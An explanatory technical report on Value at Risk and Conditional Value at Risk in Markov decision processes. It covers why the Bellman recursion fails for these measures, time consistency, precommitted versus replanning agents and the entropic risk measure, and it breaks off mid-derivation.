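# Value at Risk and Conditional Value at Risk in sequential decisions: why dynamic programming fails and how they are approximated

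## Background: sequential decisions, and what VaR and CVaR measure

In a sequential decision problem, a person or program acts, observes a random outcome, and acts again, so the final result depends on the whole series of choices and outcomes. The aim is usually to maximize the average total reward. Dynamic programming does this efficiently by finding the best choice at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on back to the start. The method goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, and most algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards, are based on it.

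An average does not show how widely results vary. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2024), in *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria*, compare two lotteries that both have a mean of 50. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 50 for certain. Most people take the certain 50. In some applications, the bad outcomes matter more than the average. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give autonomous driving, the timing of liver transplants, HIV treatment and selling off investments as examples.

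Value at Risk (VaR) and Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) are the two most common ways to quantify bad outcomes. Both depend on a level α, the fraction of worst outcomes to consider. At a level of 5%, VaR is roughly the result that a plan falls short of 5% of the time, and CVaR is the average result over that worst 5%. Both measures come from finance. Nearly all banks and regulators were using VaR when Acerbi and Tasche (2001) argued in *Expected Shortfall* for replacing it with CVaR, and banking regulation has since adopted CVaR too. Neither measure fits dynamic programming as the average does, because both lack a property of the average that the method relies on.

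### Markov decision processes and policies

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a probability p(s' | s, a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a, s') for that move. The process is called "Markov" because the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

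The return is the total reward over a whole run. If the run never ends, we multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that the total stays finite. A run with a fixed number of steps needs no discounting. Even when every choice follows a fixed rule, the return is random because the path still depends on chance, so each rule has a probability distribution of returns. The expected return, VaR and CVaR each summarise this distribution as a single number.

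A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind, a history-dependent policy, can use every state and action so far. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Any of these can be deterministic or can randomise between actions. History-dependent policies can take a lot of memory to store, and Grand-Clément notes that randomised ones are hard to justify to practitioners in a field like medicine, where they would leave part of a treatment decision to chance. Simpler policies are enough to maximise expected return, but Hau and colleagues warn that for VaR and CVaR there may be no optimal policy that is stationary or deterministic.

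### A small decision tree

The following example shows most of the problems and how each remedy addresses them. It starts with a fair coin toss. Tails leads to state T, which pays 10. Heads leads to state H, which offers a choice between a safe option that pays 9 and a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 40 with probability 0.8.

Only H offers a choice, so there are two deterministic policies, the safe plan and the gamble plan. Before the coin lands, they give these distributions of the return:

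| Return | 0 | 9 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the safe plan | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability under the gamble plan | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The probabilities 0.1 and 0.4 are the gamble's probabilities multiplied by the coin's one half. Only one path leads to H, so a policy that uses the history has no advantage here over a stationary one. Any difficulty in this tree therefore comes from the objective, not from the policy's lack of memory.

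### The Bellman recursion for expected return

Write V(s, t) for the largest expected reward that one can still collect from state s at time t. After the last step V is zero. Before that,

V(s, t) = max over a of Σ p(s' | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s') + V(s', t + 1) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s'. This is the Bellman recursion. In the tree, the safe option at H is worth 9 and the gamble 0.2 · 0 + 0.8 · 40 = 32, so V(H) = 32 and the gamble is the right choice. The value at the start is then 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 32 = 21. The safe plan would give 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 9 = 9.5.

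The choice at H did not depend on T, its rewards, or the probability of reaching H, which is why the recursion takes so much less computation than comparing whole policies. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2^100 deterministic Markov policies, about 10^30, but the recursion needs only a hundred comparisons between two actions. Maximising the expected return directly over action probabilities would also be awkward. In a two-stage example from Grand-Clément, the expected return contains products of probabilities from different stages, so it is not concave in the policy and the usual guarantees of convex optimisation do not apply.

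Two properties of the mean justify deciding at H in isolation. One is that the mean of a total is the mean of the conditional means:

E[X] = Σ P(s) · E[X | s],

where s runs over the possible states after the first step. Probability textbooks call this the tower property. The gamble plan's mean, computed from the full distribution, is 0.1 · 0 + 0.5 · 10 + 0.4 · 40 = 21, which agrees with the result of the recursion. A single number for each later state, its conditional mean, holds everything about the future that the earlier calculation needs.

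The other property is monotonicity, which means that a better continuation never makes the whole worse. The weights P(s) are never negative, so raising E[X | s] at one state with the others fixed cannot lower the total. Replacing the safe option with the gamble raises the conditional mean at H by 23 and the mean at the start by half of that, 11.5.

Together these prove that the recursion finds the best policy among all policies, including those with a memory. In any history-dependent policy, the expected reward of the last decision is an average over actions, so whatever the history, it cannot exceed the expected reward of the best action in the current state. Replacing the last decision with that action therefore lowers no earlier value, by monotonicity. Repeating this one step earlier at a time, back to the start, gives a deterministic Markov policy at least as good as the original. For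 infinite discounted runs, Grand-Clément proves that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state at once, and that its values are the only solution of the Bellman equation. One can compute these values by applying the recursion repeatedly to any initial guess, since each application shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ.

The recursion also uses the fact that adding a known reward to a random one raises the mean by exactly that reward. VaR and CVaR behave in the same way, and both are monotone, so a return that is higher in every outcome never gets a lower value. Unlike the mean, however, they do not satisfy the tower property. According to Hau and colleagues, this property fails for most static risk measures, which are applied once, to the distribution of the whole return. The notable exception is the entropic risk measure, which averages exponentials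 of the return.

### Value at Risk and the threshold probability

VaR is a quantile of the return, and a quantile has two reasonable definitions. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, keep them carefully apart. The lower α-quantile is the smallest x for which P[X ≤ x] ≥ α. The upper α-quantile is the largest z for which P[X < z] ≤ α. VaR is the upper one:

VaR_α(X) = sup { z : P[X < z] ≤ α }.

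The two quantiles agree when the return has a smooth, strictly positive density. They can differ when the distribution has atoms, which are single values with positive probability. A finite MDP with a fixed number of steps has only finitely many possible returns, so its return distributions consist entirely of atoms. For example, the safe plan returns 9 or 10, each with probability 0.5. At level 0.5, the lower quantile is 9, because the return is at most 9 with probability 0.5, and the upper quantile is 10, because the return is below 10 with probability no more than 0.5. VaR is the upper quantile, so it is 10 at level 0.5, but it is 9 at level 0.49.

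These jumps are typical. The gamble plan has a VaR of 0 at every level below 0.1, of 10 from 0.1 up to 0.6, and of 40 from there on. Raising the level from 0.099 to 0.1 therefore raises the VaR by 10, even though the plan is the same. Jumps can also make VaR hard to estimate. Suppose we simulate n runs and estimate the quantile by the outcome at rank nα (rounded down). Acerbi and Tasche show that this estimate need not converge when the two quantiles differ. For the safe plan at level 0.5, it would keep switching between 9 and 10, depending on which outcome had occurred more often so far.

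One can also turn the question round. VaR fixes a probability and asks for a return. The threshold probability fixes a target return z and asks for P[X < z], the probability of missing it. The definition of VaR ties the two together exactly:

VaR_α(X) ≥ z if and only if P[X < z] ≤ α.

So the best VaR that any policy can reach at level α is the highest target that some policy misses with probability at most α. In the tree, with α = 0.15, the best VaR is 10. The gamble plan misses a target of 10 with probability 0.1, which is below α. For a target slightly above 10, the gamble plan misses with probability 0.6 and the safe plan always misses. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) make the same link in engineering terms in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, where a limit on VaR is equivalent to a "chance constraint", a cap on the probability of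 a bad event.

The equivalence also shows that VaR ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. If the gamble's bad outcome were −1000 instead of 0, the gamble plan's VaR at 0.15 would still be 10, because the bad outcome has probability 0.1, which is less than 0.15. In the 2001 paper, Acerbi and Tasche describe VaR as the answer to "what is the minimum loss in the worst cases?", which is an odd thing to want to know. Sarykalin and colleagues see both a drawback and an advantage in ignoring the extreme tail. It allows very large hidden risks, as with some option positions that lose enormous sums very rarely. But when the model of the extreme tail is poor, a measure that does not depend on it is statistically more stable and may do better on new data.

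### Three ways to write Conditional Value at Risk

CVaR measures a more natural quantity, the average outcome in the worst cases. It is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk or tail mean. It has three equal standard forms, and the later methods differ largely in which one they start from.

The tail average comes closest to the verbal description. Line up the outcomes from worst to best, take probability α from the bottom, and average. For the gamble plan at level 0.5 the bottom half consists of the 0.1 of probability on the return 0 and another 0.4 taken from the return 10:

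CVaR = (0.1 · 0 + 0.4 · 10) / 0.5 = 8.

The return 10 has probability 0.5 in all, and only 0.4 of it goes into the average. That splitting of an atom is easy to get wrong. The mean of all outcomes at or below VaR would be 5 / 0.6 ≈ 8.33, and the mean of those strictly below it would be 0. Neither is CVaR, despite the word "conditional" in the name. Acerbi and Tasche write the correction into the definition. With x for the lower α-quantile,

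CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) · ( E[X · 1{X ≤ x}] + x · (α − P[X ≤ x]) ),

where 1{X ≤ x} is 1 when the return is at most x and 0 otherwise. The second term removes the surplus probability at x. Here it gives (5 + 10 · (0.5 − 0.6)) / 0.5 = 8 again. Sarykalin and colleagues have a similar case with six equally likely scenarios and a tail of probability 5/12. The tail holds two and a half scenarios, so the two worst get a weight of 2/5 each and the third worst a weight of 1/5.

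Equivalently, CVaR is the average of the quantiles at all levels from 0 to α, so it is never above VaR at the same level and changes continuously with α, whereas VaR can jump. It approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches 0 and equals the mean at α = 1. The average of the worst fraction α of a sample also converges to CVaR as the sample grows, even when the sample quantile does not converge, as with the safe plan at α = 0.5.

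The threshold form is due to Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Written for rewards it is

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of ( z − (1/α) · E[(z − X)⁺] ),

where (z − X)⁺ is the shortfall below z, or zero if there is none. One picks a threshold z, credits oneself with z, and subtracts the expected shortfall multiplied by 1/α. To see why the best z is a quantile, raise z a little. The credit grows at rate 1 and the penalty at rate P[X < z]/α. As long as the probability below z is less than α, raising z pays, and once the probability at or below z exceeds α it costs. The maximum lies where the two balance. For the gamble plan at level 0.5, z = 9 gives 9 − 2 · 0.9 = 7.2, z = 10 gives 10 − 2 · 1 = 8, and z = 12 gives 12 − 2 · 2.2 = 7.6. The peak is at 10, the plan's VaR, and its height is the CVaR. For the safe plan every z from 9 to 10 gives exactly 9. That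 flat stretch is the interval between the lower and the upper quantile, as Acerbi and Tasche prove in general.

This form made CVaR practical to optimise. VaR computed from scenarios is hard to optimise because it can have many local optima. The threshold form is maximised over the decision and z together, which gives VaR as a by-product, so VaR need not be known in advance. If the return is a concave function of the decision, as in portfolio choice, the joint problem is convex. With sampled scenarios and a linear return, it becomes a linear program. The 1999 paper assumed distributions without jumps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) covers discrete distributions, which scenarios and finite MDPs produce. The form is important for sequential problems because the expression in brackets is an ordinary expectation once z is fixed.

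In the reweighting form CVaR is a worst-case mean. Let q be the true probabilities of the outcomes. Choose new probabilities ξ that make the mean as low as possible, under the restriction that no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as before:

CVaR_α(X) = min { Σ ξ(ω) · X(ω) : ξ(ω) ≤ q(ω)/α for every outcome ω, Σ ξ(ω) = 1, ξ(ω) ≥ 0 }.

At level 0.5, probabilities can at most double. Under the gamble plan, the probability of the return 0 can rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 goes to the return 10, whose limit is 1. The mean is then 0.2 · 0 + 0.8 · 10 = 8. Under the safe plan, the return 9 can take all of the probability, so the mean is 9. The minimum always raises the probabilities of the worst outcomes to their limits first, which gives the tail average. It can help to picture an opponent who changes the probabilities within these limits, but this picture can mislead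 once the decision-maker and the opponent both act over several steps.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have and called measures with all four coherent. The properties are stated here for rewards, where higher values are better. First, a return that is higher in every outcome gets at least as high a value. Second, adding a guaranteed amount to a return raises its value by that amount. Third, multiplying a return by a positive factor multiplies its value by the same factor. Fourth, the value of two returns held together is at least the sum of their separate values, so pooling risks never lowers the total value. This last property is usually called subadditivity because the paper states it for risk, where lower is better and the inequality is reversed.

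CVaR has all four properties, but VaR lacks the last. Acerbi and Tasche give a counterexample with two bonds that cannot both default. Suppose each bond loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing, and α = 0.05. Each bond alone has a VaR of 0, because its probability of loss is below 0.05. Both bonds together lose 100 with probability 0.08, which is above 0.05, so their joint VaR is −100. An investor who chooses by VaR would rather put everything into one bond than hold half of each, although the half-and-half portfolio can never lose more than 50. Under CVaR, the half-and-half portfolio is better, at −50 compared with −100 · 0.04/0.05 = −80 for one bond. The two full bonds together have a CVaR of −100, which is better than the sum of their separate CVaRs, −160.

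CVaR can never fail in this way, and a 2001 paper by Acerbi and Tasche gives a simple argument for the case of a sample. Record n joint results for X and Y, and find the w worst rows for the sum X + Y. The average of X over those rows is at least its average over its own w worst rows, because no other w rows have a lower average of X. The same holds for Y. Adding the two inequalities gives the property.

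How much coherence should count is partly a matter of taste. Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call VaR a risk measure at all. For normally distributed returns, the choice between VaR and CVaR matters little because each is the mean minus a constant times the standard deviation. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that, in this case, minimising variance and optimising either measure all lead to the same portfolio when a required mean return is binding and the tail is no more than half of the distribution. Returns in an MDP with a few large branches are far from normal, so the choice matters there. Coherence also has a structural benefit. Under a technical continuity condition, a measure is coherent exactly when it can be written as a worst-case mean over a fixed set of reweightings, as CVaR is above. VaR cannot be written this way. This form does not make CVaR easier than VaR in sequential problems,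 and in one respect CVaR is harder.

### Signs and levels in the literature

This report treats outcomes as rewards, so bad outcomes lie in the lower tail and the goal is to maximise VaR or CVaR. A smaller α means more caution. Hau and colleagues use these conventions, but many others do not, so a formula copied from one paper into another can be wrong without any visible sign.

Rockafellar and Uryasev work with losses, so their bad tail is the upper one and they minimise. Their level β is the probability outside the tail, typically 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. A CVaR at β = 0.95 in their paper corresponds to α = 0.05 here, with the sign reversed. Sarykalin and colleagues do the same but write α instead of β. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler, whose decomposition of CVaR comes up later, also use costs and write 1 − α where Hau and colleagues write α. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat the random quantity as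 a reward and use α for the size of the bad tail, but they define CVaR as a risk, with a minus sign. In their notation, the two plans of the tree have CVaRs of −9 and −8 at level 0.5, and the smaller number is better.

All these versions rank plans identically once one converts the level and the sign. The lower quantile of a loss at level 1 − α is minus the upper quantile of the reward at level α, so defining the VaR of a loss as the smallest admissible value matches the definition above.

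### The two plans seen from the start

With the definitions in place, one can value each plan of the tree before the coin falls:

| Measure | Safe plan | Gamble plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 9.5 | 21 | gamble |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 9 | 8 | safe |
| VaR at level 0.15 | 9 | 10 | gamble |
| Probability of a return below 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | gamble |
| Probability of a return below 9 | 0 | 0.1 | safe |

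Maximising CVaR at level 0.5 means choosing the safe plan, which gives up 11.5 of expected return to raise the average of the worst half of outcomes by 1. The gamble's prize of 40 does not affect the gamble plan's CVaR, because it lies entirely in the better half of the distribution. Even with a prize of four million, that CVaR would still be 8. Randomising does not help, because a policy that gambles at H with probability q has a CVaR of 9 − q at this level, which is highest when q is 0.

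Which plan ranks higher depends on the level as well as the measure. The safe plan has the higher CVaR at every level below 37/60, about 0.617, and the gamble plan has the higher CVaR above that. The ranking by VaR changes more often. The safe plan has the higher VaR at levels below 0.1, and the gamble plan does from 0.1 up to 0.5. Both plans have a VaR of 10 from 0.5 up to 0.6, and the gamble plan has the higher VaR again from 0.6.

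All of these comparisons are made at the start, over the whole tree. If the decision-maker instead compares the two options at H after the coin has come up heads, using the same measure at the same level, the choice reverses for both CVaR at 0.5 and VaR at 0.15.

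## Why the worst part of a total cannot be computed step by step

Before the coin lands, the safe plan has a CVaR of 9 at level 0.5 and the gamble plan has 8, so an agent that maximises CVaR plans to take the safe option if it gets to H. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent recalculates. The payment at T is no longer possible, so the worst half of the gamble is made up of probability 0.2 from the return of 0 and 0.3 from the return of 40. Its CVaR is 0.3 · 40 / 0.5 = 24. The safe option still has a CVaR of 9, so the agent abandons its plan and gambles.

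Under VaR at level 0.15, the agent's preference reverses in the opposite direction. At the start, the plan to gamble is better. But at H the gamble pays 0 with probability 0.2, which is more than 0.15, so its VaR is 0 and the agent takes the safe 9.

| Measure | Safe, from the start | Gamble, from the start | Safe, at H | Gamble, at H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 24 |
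| VaR at level 0.15 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The agent has learned nothing surprising in between. It knew before the toss that heads was possible and what H would offer.

### Time consistency

Write ρ(X) for the value of a return X at the start and ρ(X | s) for its value on reaching state s, computed with the same measure from the distribution of X given s. The measure is time consistent if

ρ(X | s) ≥ ρ(Y | s) for every possible next state s implies ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).

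In the tree, both plans pay 10 at T, and under CVaR the gamble plan is better at H. The gamble plan is therefore at least as good as the safe plan in every state tomorrow, yet it is worse today. Under VaR, the same is true of the safe plan. *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives* (Cheridito and Stadje, 2009) discusses further examples for VaR.

CVaR can even be negative today when it is certain to be positive tomorrow. *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which a position has six equally likely final values. If the first step goes up, they are −10, 12 and 14, and if it goes down, they are −20, 22 and 22. At level 2/3, the CVaR after either step is the average of the two worst values out of three, which is 1 in both cases. Today it is the average of the four worst out of six, −20,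 −10, 12 and 14, which is −1. A supervisor who accepts positions with a CVaR of at least zero would reject this one today, despite knowing that it will pass tomorrow.

Time consistency is closely tied to the Bellman recursion. For measures that are worst-case means over a fixed set of probabilities, Artzner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to

ρ(X) = ρ( ρ(X | S) ),

where S is the random next state. This is the tower property with ρ in place of the mean. If it holds, time consistency follows from monotonicity, since raising ρ(X | s) in some states cannot lower the outer value. For the converse, replace X by a return that pays exactly ρ(X | s) for certain in each state s. The two returns have equal values in every state tomorrow, so a consistent measure must give them equal values today. CVaR fails the equation on the gamble plan. Its values tomorrow are 10 at T and 24 at H, and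 a fair coin toss between 10 and 24 has a CVaR of 10 at level 0.5. The plan's actual CVaR is 8.

The reweighting form of CVaR shows where the equation fails. At level 0.5, a reweighting may at most double the probability of any outcome. One permitted reweighting raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 1 without changing the gamble's odds. Another raises the gamble's chance of paying 0 from 0.2 to 0.4 without changing the coin's odds. Applying both would raise the probability of a return of 0 from 0.1 to 0.4, a fourfold increase that the limit forbids. Artzner and colleagues show that time consistency requires the set of reweightings to contain every such combination.

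Some of the literature uses "time consistent" for policies instead of measures, and Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, distinguish the two senses. A policy is time consistent if it is optimal at the start and stays optimal for the remaining problem in every state it reaches. A consistent measure does not quite guarantee this. The worst possible outcome, for instance, is a consistent measure. But if T paid 0 instead of 10, both plans would have a worst outcome of 0, so the gamble plan would be optimal at the start but not at H. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, identify the missing condition as strict monotonicity, which means that an improvement in one state must raise the value today.

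### Branches that did not occur

The reversals happen because the other branches help determine which outcomes count as the worst. If the payment at T rises from 10 to 12 with H unchanged, the safe plan still has a CVaR of 9 at level 0.5, but the gamble plan now has 0.4 · 12 / 0.5 = 9.6, so the best choice at H changes from safe to gamble. The switch comes when T pays 11.25. Seen from the start, the worst half of the gamble plan's outcomes consists of the return 0, with probability 0.1, and the payment at T, with probability 0.4. The prize of 40 falls outside it, so whether gambling is better than playing safe depends on the payment at T. Seen from H, the worst half consists of the return 0 and part of the chance of winning 40.

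Whether the gamble at H is acceptable also depends on the probability of reaching H. Under VaR at level 0.15, the gamble is acceptable as long as its overall chance of paying 0 is at most 0.15, which holds when the probability of heads is at most 0.75. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, identify this dependence as the basic obstacle. The recursion works backwards, so it has to fix the action at H before any earlier action, but in general the earlier actions determine how likely H is.

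For CVaR, the threshold form puts all of this dependence into one number, the threshold z. Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, observes that z is a first-stage decision and that its best value depends on every scenario. Before the toss, z = 10 is a best threshold for the safe plan. If the agent keeps that threshold at H, it compares expected shortfalls below 10, which are 1 for the safe option and 0.2 · 10 = 2 for the gamble, so it stays with the safe option. If it re-optimises the threshold at H, it gets z = 40, the expected shortfalls become 31 and 8, and it gambles.

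### The recursion returns a wrong plan

The obvious way to adapt the Bellman recursion is to replace the mean with CVaR. On the tree, this recursion selects the gamble at H and gives a value of 10 at the start, but that plan's CVaR is 8, which is worse than the safe plan's 9. With VaR at level 0.15, the recursion selects the safe option and correctly gives its value as 9, but the gamble plan has a VaR of 10. Remembering the history would not help here, since only one path leads to H.

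Another adaptation imposes the risk requirement separately in every state. Defourny and colleagues test it on a two-step problem in which the agent maximises the expected return while keeping the probability of a positive return at least 0.5. The best deterministic policy has an expected return of 1.12 and a positive return with probability 0.52. Imposing the requirement in each intermediate state guarantees it overall, but lowers the expected return to 0.92. With randomised actions, the expected return drops only from 1.32 to 1.29. They still recommend the statewise method as a heuristic, because an agent that uses it has no reason to change its plan later. Nested risk measures, covered in a later section, go further and make the stepwise calculation itself the objective.

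### The best policy may need a memory

In a second example, the best policy has to act differently in the same state depending on what the agent has already earned. The agent first earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, then reaches state M either way, where it faces the same choice as in H. It maximises CVaR at level 0.2.

| Choice in M after earning 0 | Choice in M after earning 10 | CVaR at level 0.2 |
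|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 9 |
| gamble | gamble | 5 |
| safe | gamble | 9 |
| gamble | safe | 9.5 |

In the last row, the return is 0 with probability 0.1 and the next worst return is 19, so the worst fifth is half zeros and half nineteens, which average 9.5. No policy that ignores the earnings does better than 9, even if it randomises in M.

The pattern follows from the threshold, whose best value for the winning policy is 19. An agent that has earned nothing still needs 19, which the safe option cannot provide, so it gambles. An agent that has earned 10 needs only 9 more, which is exactly what the safe option provides. The transition probabilities and rewards from M onwards are the same in both cases, so a model that is Markov for the expected return can leave out the reward already earned, which CVaR needs. *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and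 Morimura, 2015) points out that the same holds for an agent that maximises its chance of reaching a target. The running-total method adds the reward already earned to the state.

### Precommitting, replanning and foreseeing

An agent with a time-inconsistent goal can respond in at least three ways. A precommitted agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out. A replanning agent, which economists call naive, optimises again in every state, with the same risk measure at the same level, and follows the latest plan. An agent that economists call sophisticated foresees its own replanning and picks the first action that is best given its later choices.

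On the tree, under CVaR at level 0.5, the precommitted agent gets 9, while the foreseeing and replanning agents both end up with the gamble plan and get 8. Before the toss, the foreseeing agent would pay up to 1 to have the gamble removed from H, but the replanning agent would pay nothing because it expects to take the safe option.

All three can behave differently when the problem includes an earlier decision. *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models* (Rudloff, Street and Valladão, 2014) defines a policy as time consistent exactly when the agent will carry out its planned decisions. In its example, an investor starts with 1 and invests over two periods. A riskless asset keeps its value, and a risky one doubles or halves with equal probability in each period. The investor maximises the average of the expected final wealth and the CVaR at level 0.05, which here is the final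 wealth in the worst of four equally likely scenarios. The best plan puts half of the money into the risky asset in the first period, then everything in the second after a gain and nothing after a loss. But an investor who optimises again after a gain moves everything into the riskless asset.

| Investor | Risky share at first | Risky share after a gain | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| precommitted | one half | all | 1.031 |
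| replanning | one half | none | 0.938 |
| foreseeing | none | none | 1 |

The replanning investor accepts the first risk in order to make a second investment, then doesn't make it, and so does worse than an investor who never invests in the risky asset. Rudloff and colleagues propose the difference between the planned and implemented scores, here about 0.094, as a measure of the loss caused by inconsistency.

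Replanning can also lead to a choice that is worse in every possible outcome. In an example from Osogami and Morimura, a traveller drives from A to C by way of B or B′, each 10 minutes from A, and wants to minimise the tail average, the mean of the worst 20% of travel times. Traffic is busy with probability 0.2, and the traveller finds out at B or B′. Driving from B to C takes 50 minutes in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. The direct road from B′ to C takes 60 minutes in normal traffic. In busy traffic it takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and 150 otherwise. A 5-minute link also connects B′ to B. One best plan from A is to drive to B′ and take the direct road if traffic is busy, which gives a tail average of 96 minutes. But a traveller who recalculates at B′ in busy traffic finds a tail average of 150 minutes on the direct road and 115 by way of B, and so takes the link. The link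 is also quicker in normal traffic, so this traveller always goes from A to B′ to B to C, which takes 5 minutes longer than driving straight to B, whatever the traffic.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, compare precommitment and replanning in a simulated grid where the agent starts in the top left corner. The reward is 3 for leaving the grid on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling off the bottom. Any move may slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. With CVaR at level 0.18, the precommitted agent heads right from every square, even from the bottom row, where an agent starting afresh at the same level would leave on the left. The replanning agent sets out to the right but turns back once it has slipped to a lower row. The precommitted agent takes its late risks "for the sake of its former self". The lower rows belong to the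 worst part of the distribution as seen from the start, and CVaR is a plain average inside that part, so the agent gains nothing from being cautious there.

### Is inconsistency a defect?

The argument against static VaR and CVaR has four premises. The first, which nobody disputes, is that an agent in H knows that T will not happen. The second is that a reasonable choice depends only on what can still happen. Shapiro states this as the principle that optimal decisions should not depend on "scenarios which we already know cannot happen". The third is that the agent's attitude to risk has not changed, so it should judge the remaining options with the same measure at the same level. The fourth is that a reasonable agent does not adopt a plan that it will later have good reason to abandon. Under CVaR at level 0.5, the first three premises require the gamble at H, but the best plan from the start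 requires the safe option, so no agent can satisfy all four while optimizing CVaR from the start. The critics conclude that this goal is at fault. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian report in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* that critics regard such reversals as "a staple of irrational behavior", but also note that practitioners keep the static measure because it is easy to specify, calibrate and explain.

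Osogami and Morimura support the premise that the traveller's attitude does not change by introducing a second traveller, who sets out from B′ just as the first one arrives there. Both face the same roads and traffic. The first has already spent 10 minutes, but those minutes are added equally to every option, so it seems odd that the two should take different roads.

A defender of the static goal can answer that one traveller wants a good distribution of trips from A, while the other wants a good distribution of trips from B′. A static goal ranks whole plans by the distribution they produce from the start, and the best plan includes the safe option at H. T matters to that choice because T is part of the distribution. On this view, it is a mistake to assume that a goal set at the start also dictates a separate goal at H. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk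 Averse Stochastic Programs*, make a related point when they call the rule against changing a plan "rather vague", since it leaves open which criterion applies at later stages.

For any policy that no alternative beats in every outcome, Shapiro and Li construct measures for the later stages that, under mild conditions, make the policy time consistent. Applied to the tree, this would mean valuing the gamble at H only by the case in which it pays 0, so the decision maker would keep to the safe plan. These measures depend on the policy one wants to justify and are not law-invariant, so they hardly count as an independent standard of good choice. But the result shows that consistency alone rules out very little. The critics' argument depends on the further requirement that the same measure, at the same level, apply everywhere.

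The precommitted agent's later behaviour is the weak point of the defence. Rudloff and colleagues object that its goals after the first stage make no economic sense, because the supposedly cautious investor puts everything into the risky asset after a gain, as a risk-neutral one would. In a companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) find that a precommitted agent's caution also changes with its luck. When crossing a grid with a pit along the bottom, it takes a riskier route early on and then, having survived, keeps further away from the pit. They also find that when each step carries a 5% risk of losing a future reward, the replanning agent discounts that reward in much the same pattern as hyperbolic discounting, the standard psychological model of people who go back on their resolutions.

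Whether a precommitted plan makes sense depends on who is affected by the result and who reassesses it. If a clinic applies one treatment policy to a thousand patients, the average of the worst five hundred results is a fact about the whole group, and replanning for the patients who reach H can make that average worse. Precommitment makes sense in that case. A bank, however, is reassessed by auditors and supervisors at intermediate dates, which is one of the reasons Artzner and colleagues give for wanting a multiperiod theory. A measure that accepts tomorrow what it rejects today is a practical nuisance for them. Shapiro notes that inconsistent policies can still be carried out, and he treats consistency as a further consideration when choosing the objective.

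## The entropic risk measure: the one exception among measures of the final distribution

An agent that maximises the entropic risk measure (ERM) never has to choose between its first plan and its later preferences. For a parameter β above zero, the measure is

ERM_β(X) = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βX)].

The exponential gives low returns far more weight than high ones. At β = 0.1, a return of 0 enters the average as 1 and a return of 40 as 0.018. The logarithm then converts the average back into units of reward, so a guaranteed return of 9 has an ERM of 9. A larger β makes the measure more risk-averse.

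In expected utility theory, if an agent gets utility 1 − exp(−βx) from a return x, ERM is the certain amount that the agent values as much as the random return. *Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2009) describes ERM as a capital requirement. A position is acceptable if its expected utility is at least zero, and ERM is the largest amount that one can withdraw from the position while keeping it acceptable.

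### From the mean to the worst case

For small β, one can expand the exponential: E[exp(−βX)] = 1 − β·E[X] + β²·E[X²]/2 − … Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/β gives

ERM_β(X) = E[X] − (β/2) · Var(X) + terms of order β².

ERM approaches the mean as β goes to 0. For a slightly cautious agent, whose β is small, ERM is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance. This formula is exact when returns are normally distributed.

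For large β, let m be the worst possible return and p its probability. The worst outcome alone contributes p · exp(−βm) to the average, and the whole average cannot exceed exp(−βm). Taking logarithms gives

m ≤ ERM_β(X) ≤ m + (1/β) · log(1/p).

As β grows, the upper bound falls to m, so the ERM approaches the worst case. For the gamble at H, m is 0 and p is 0.2. At β = 0.2 the upper bound is 8.05 and the ERM is 8.04, so the prize of 40 already has almost no effect on the ERM.

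### Deriving the recursion

Let R(t) be the total reward from time t onwards. If the agent takes action a in state s and moves to s', then R(t) = r(s, a, s') + R(t + 1). The exponential turns this sum into a product:

exp(−β·R(t)) = exp(−β·r(s, a, s')) · exp(−β·R(t + 1)).

Once s' is known, so is the reward r(s, a, s'), and its factor comes out of the mean. Averaging over the next state gives

E[exp(−β·R(t)) | s, a] = Σ p(s' | s, a) · exp(−β·r(s, a, s')) · E[exp(−β·R(t + 1)) | s'].

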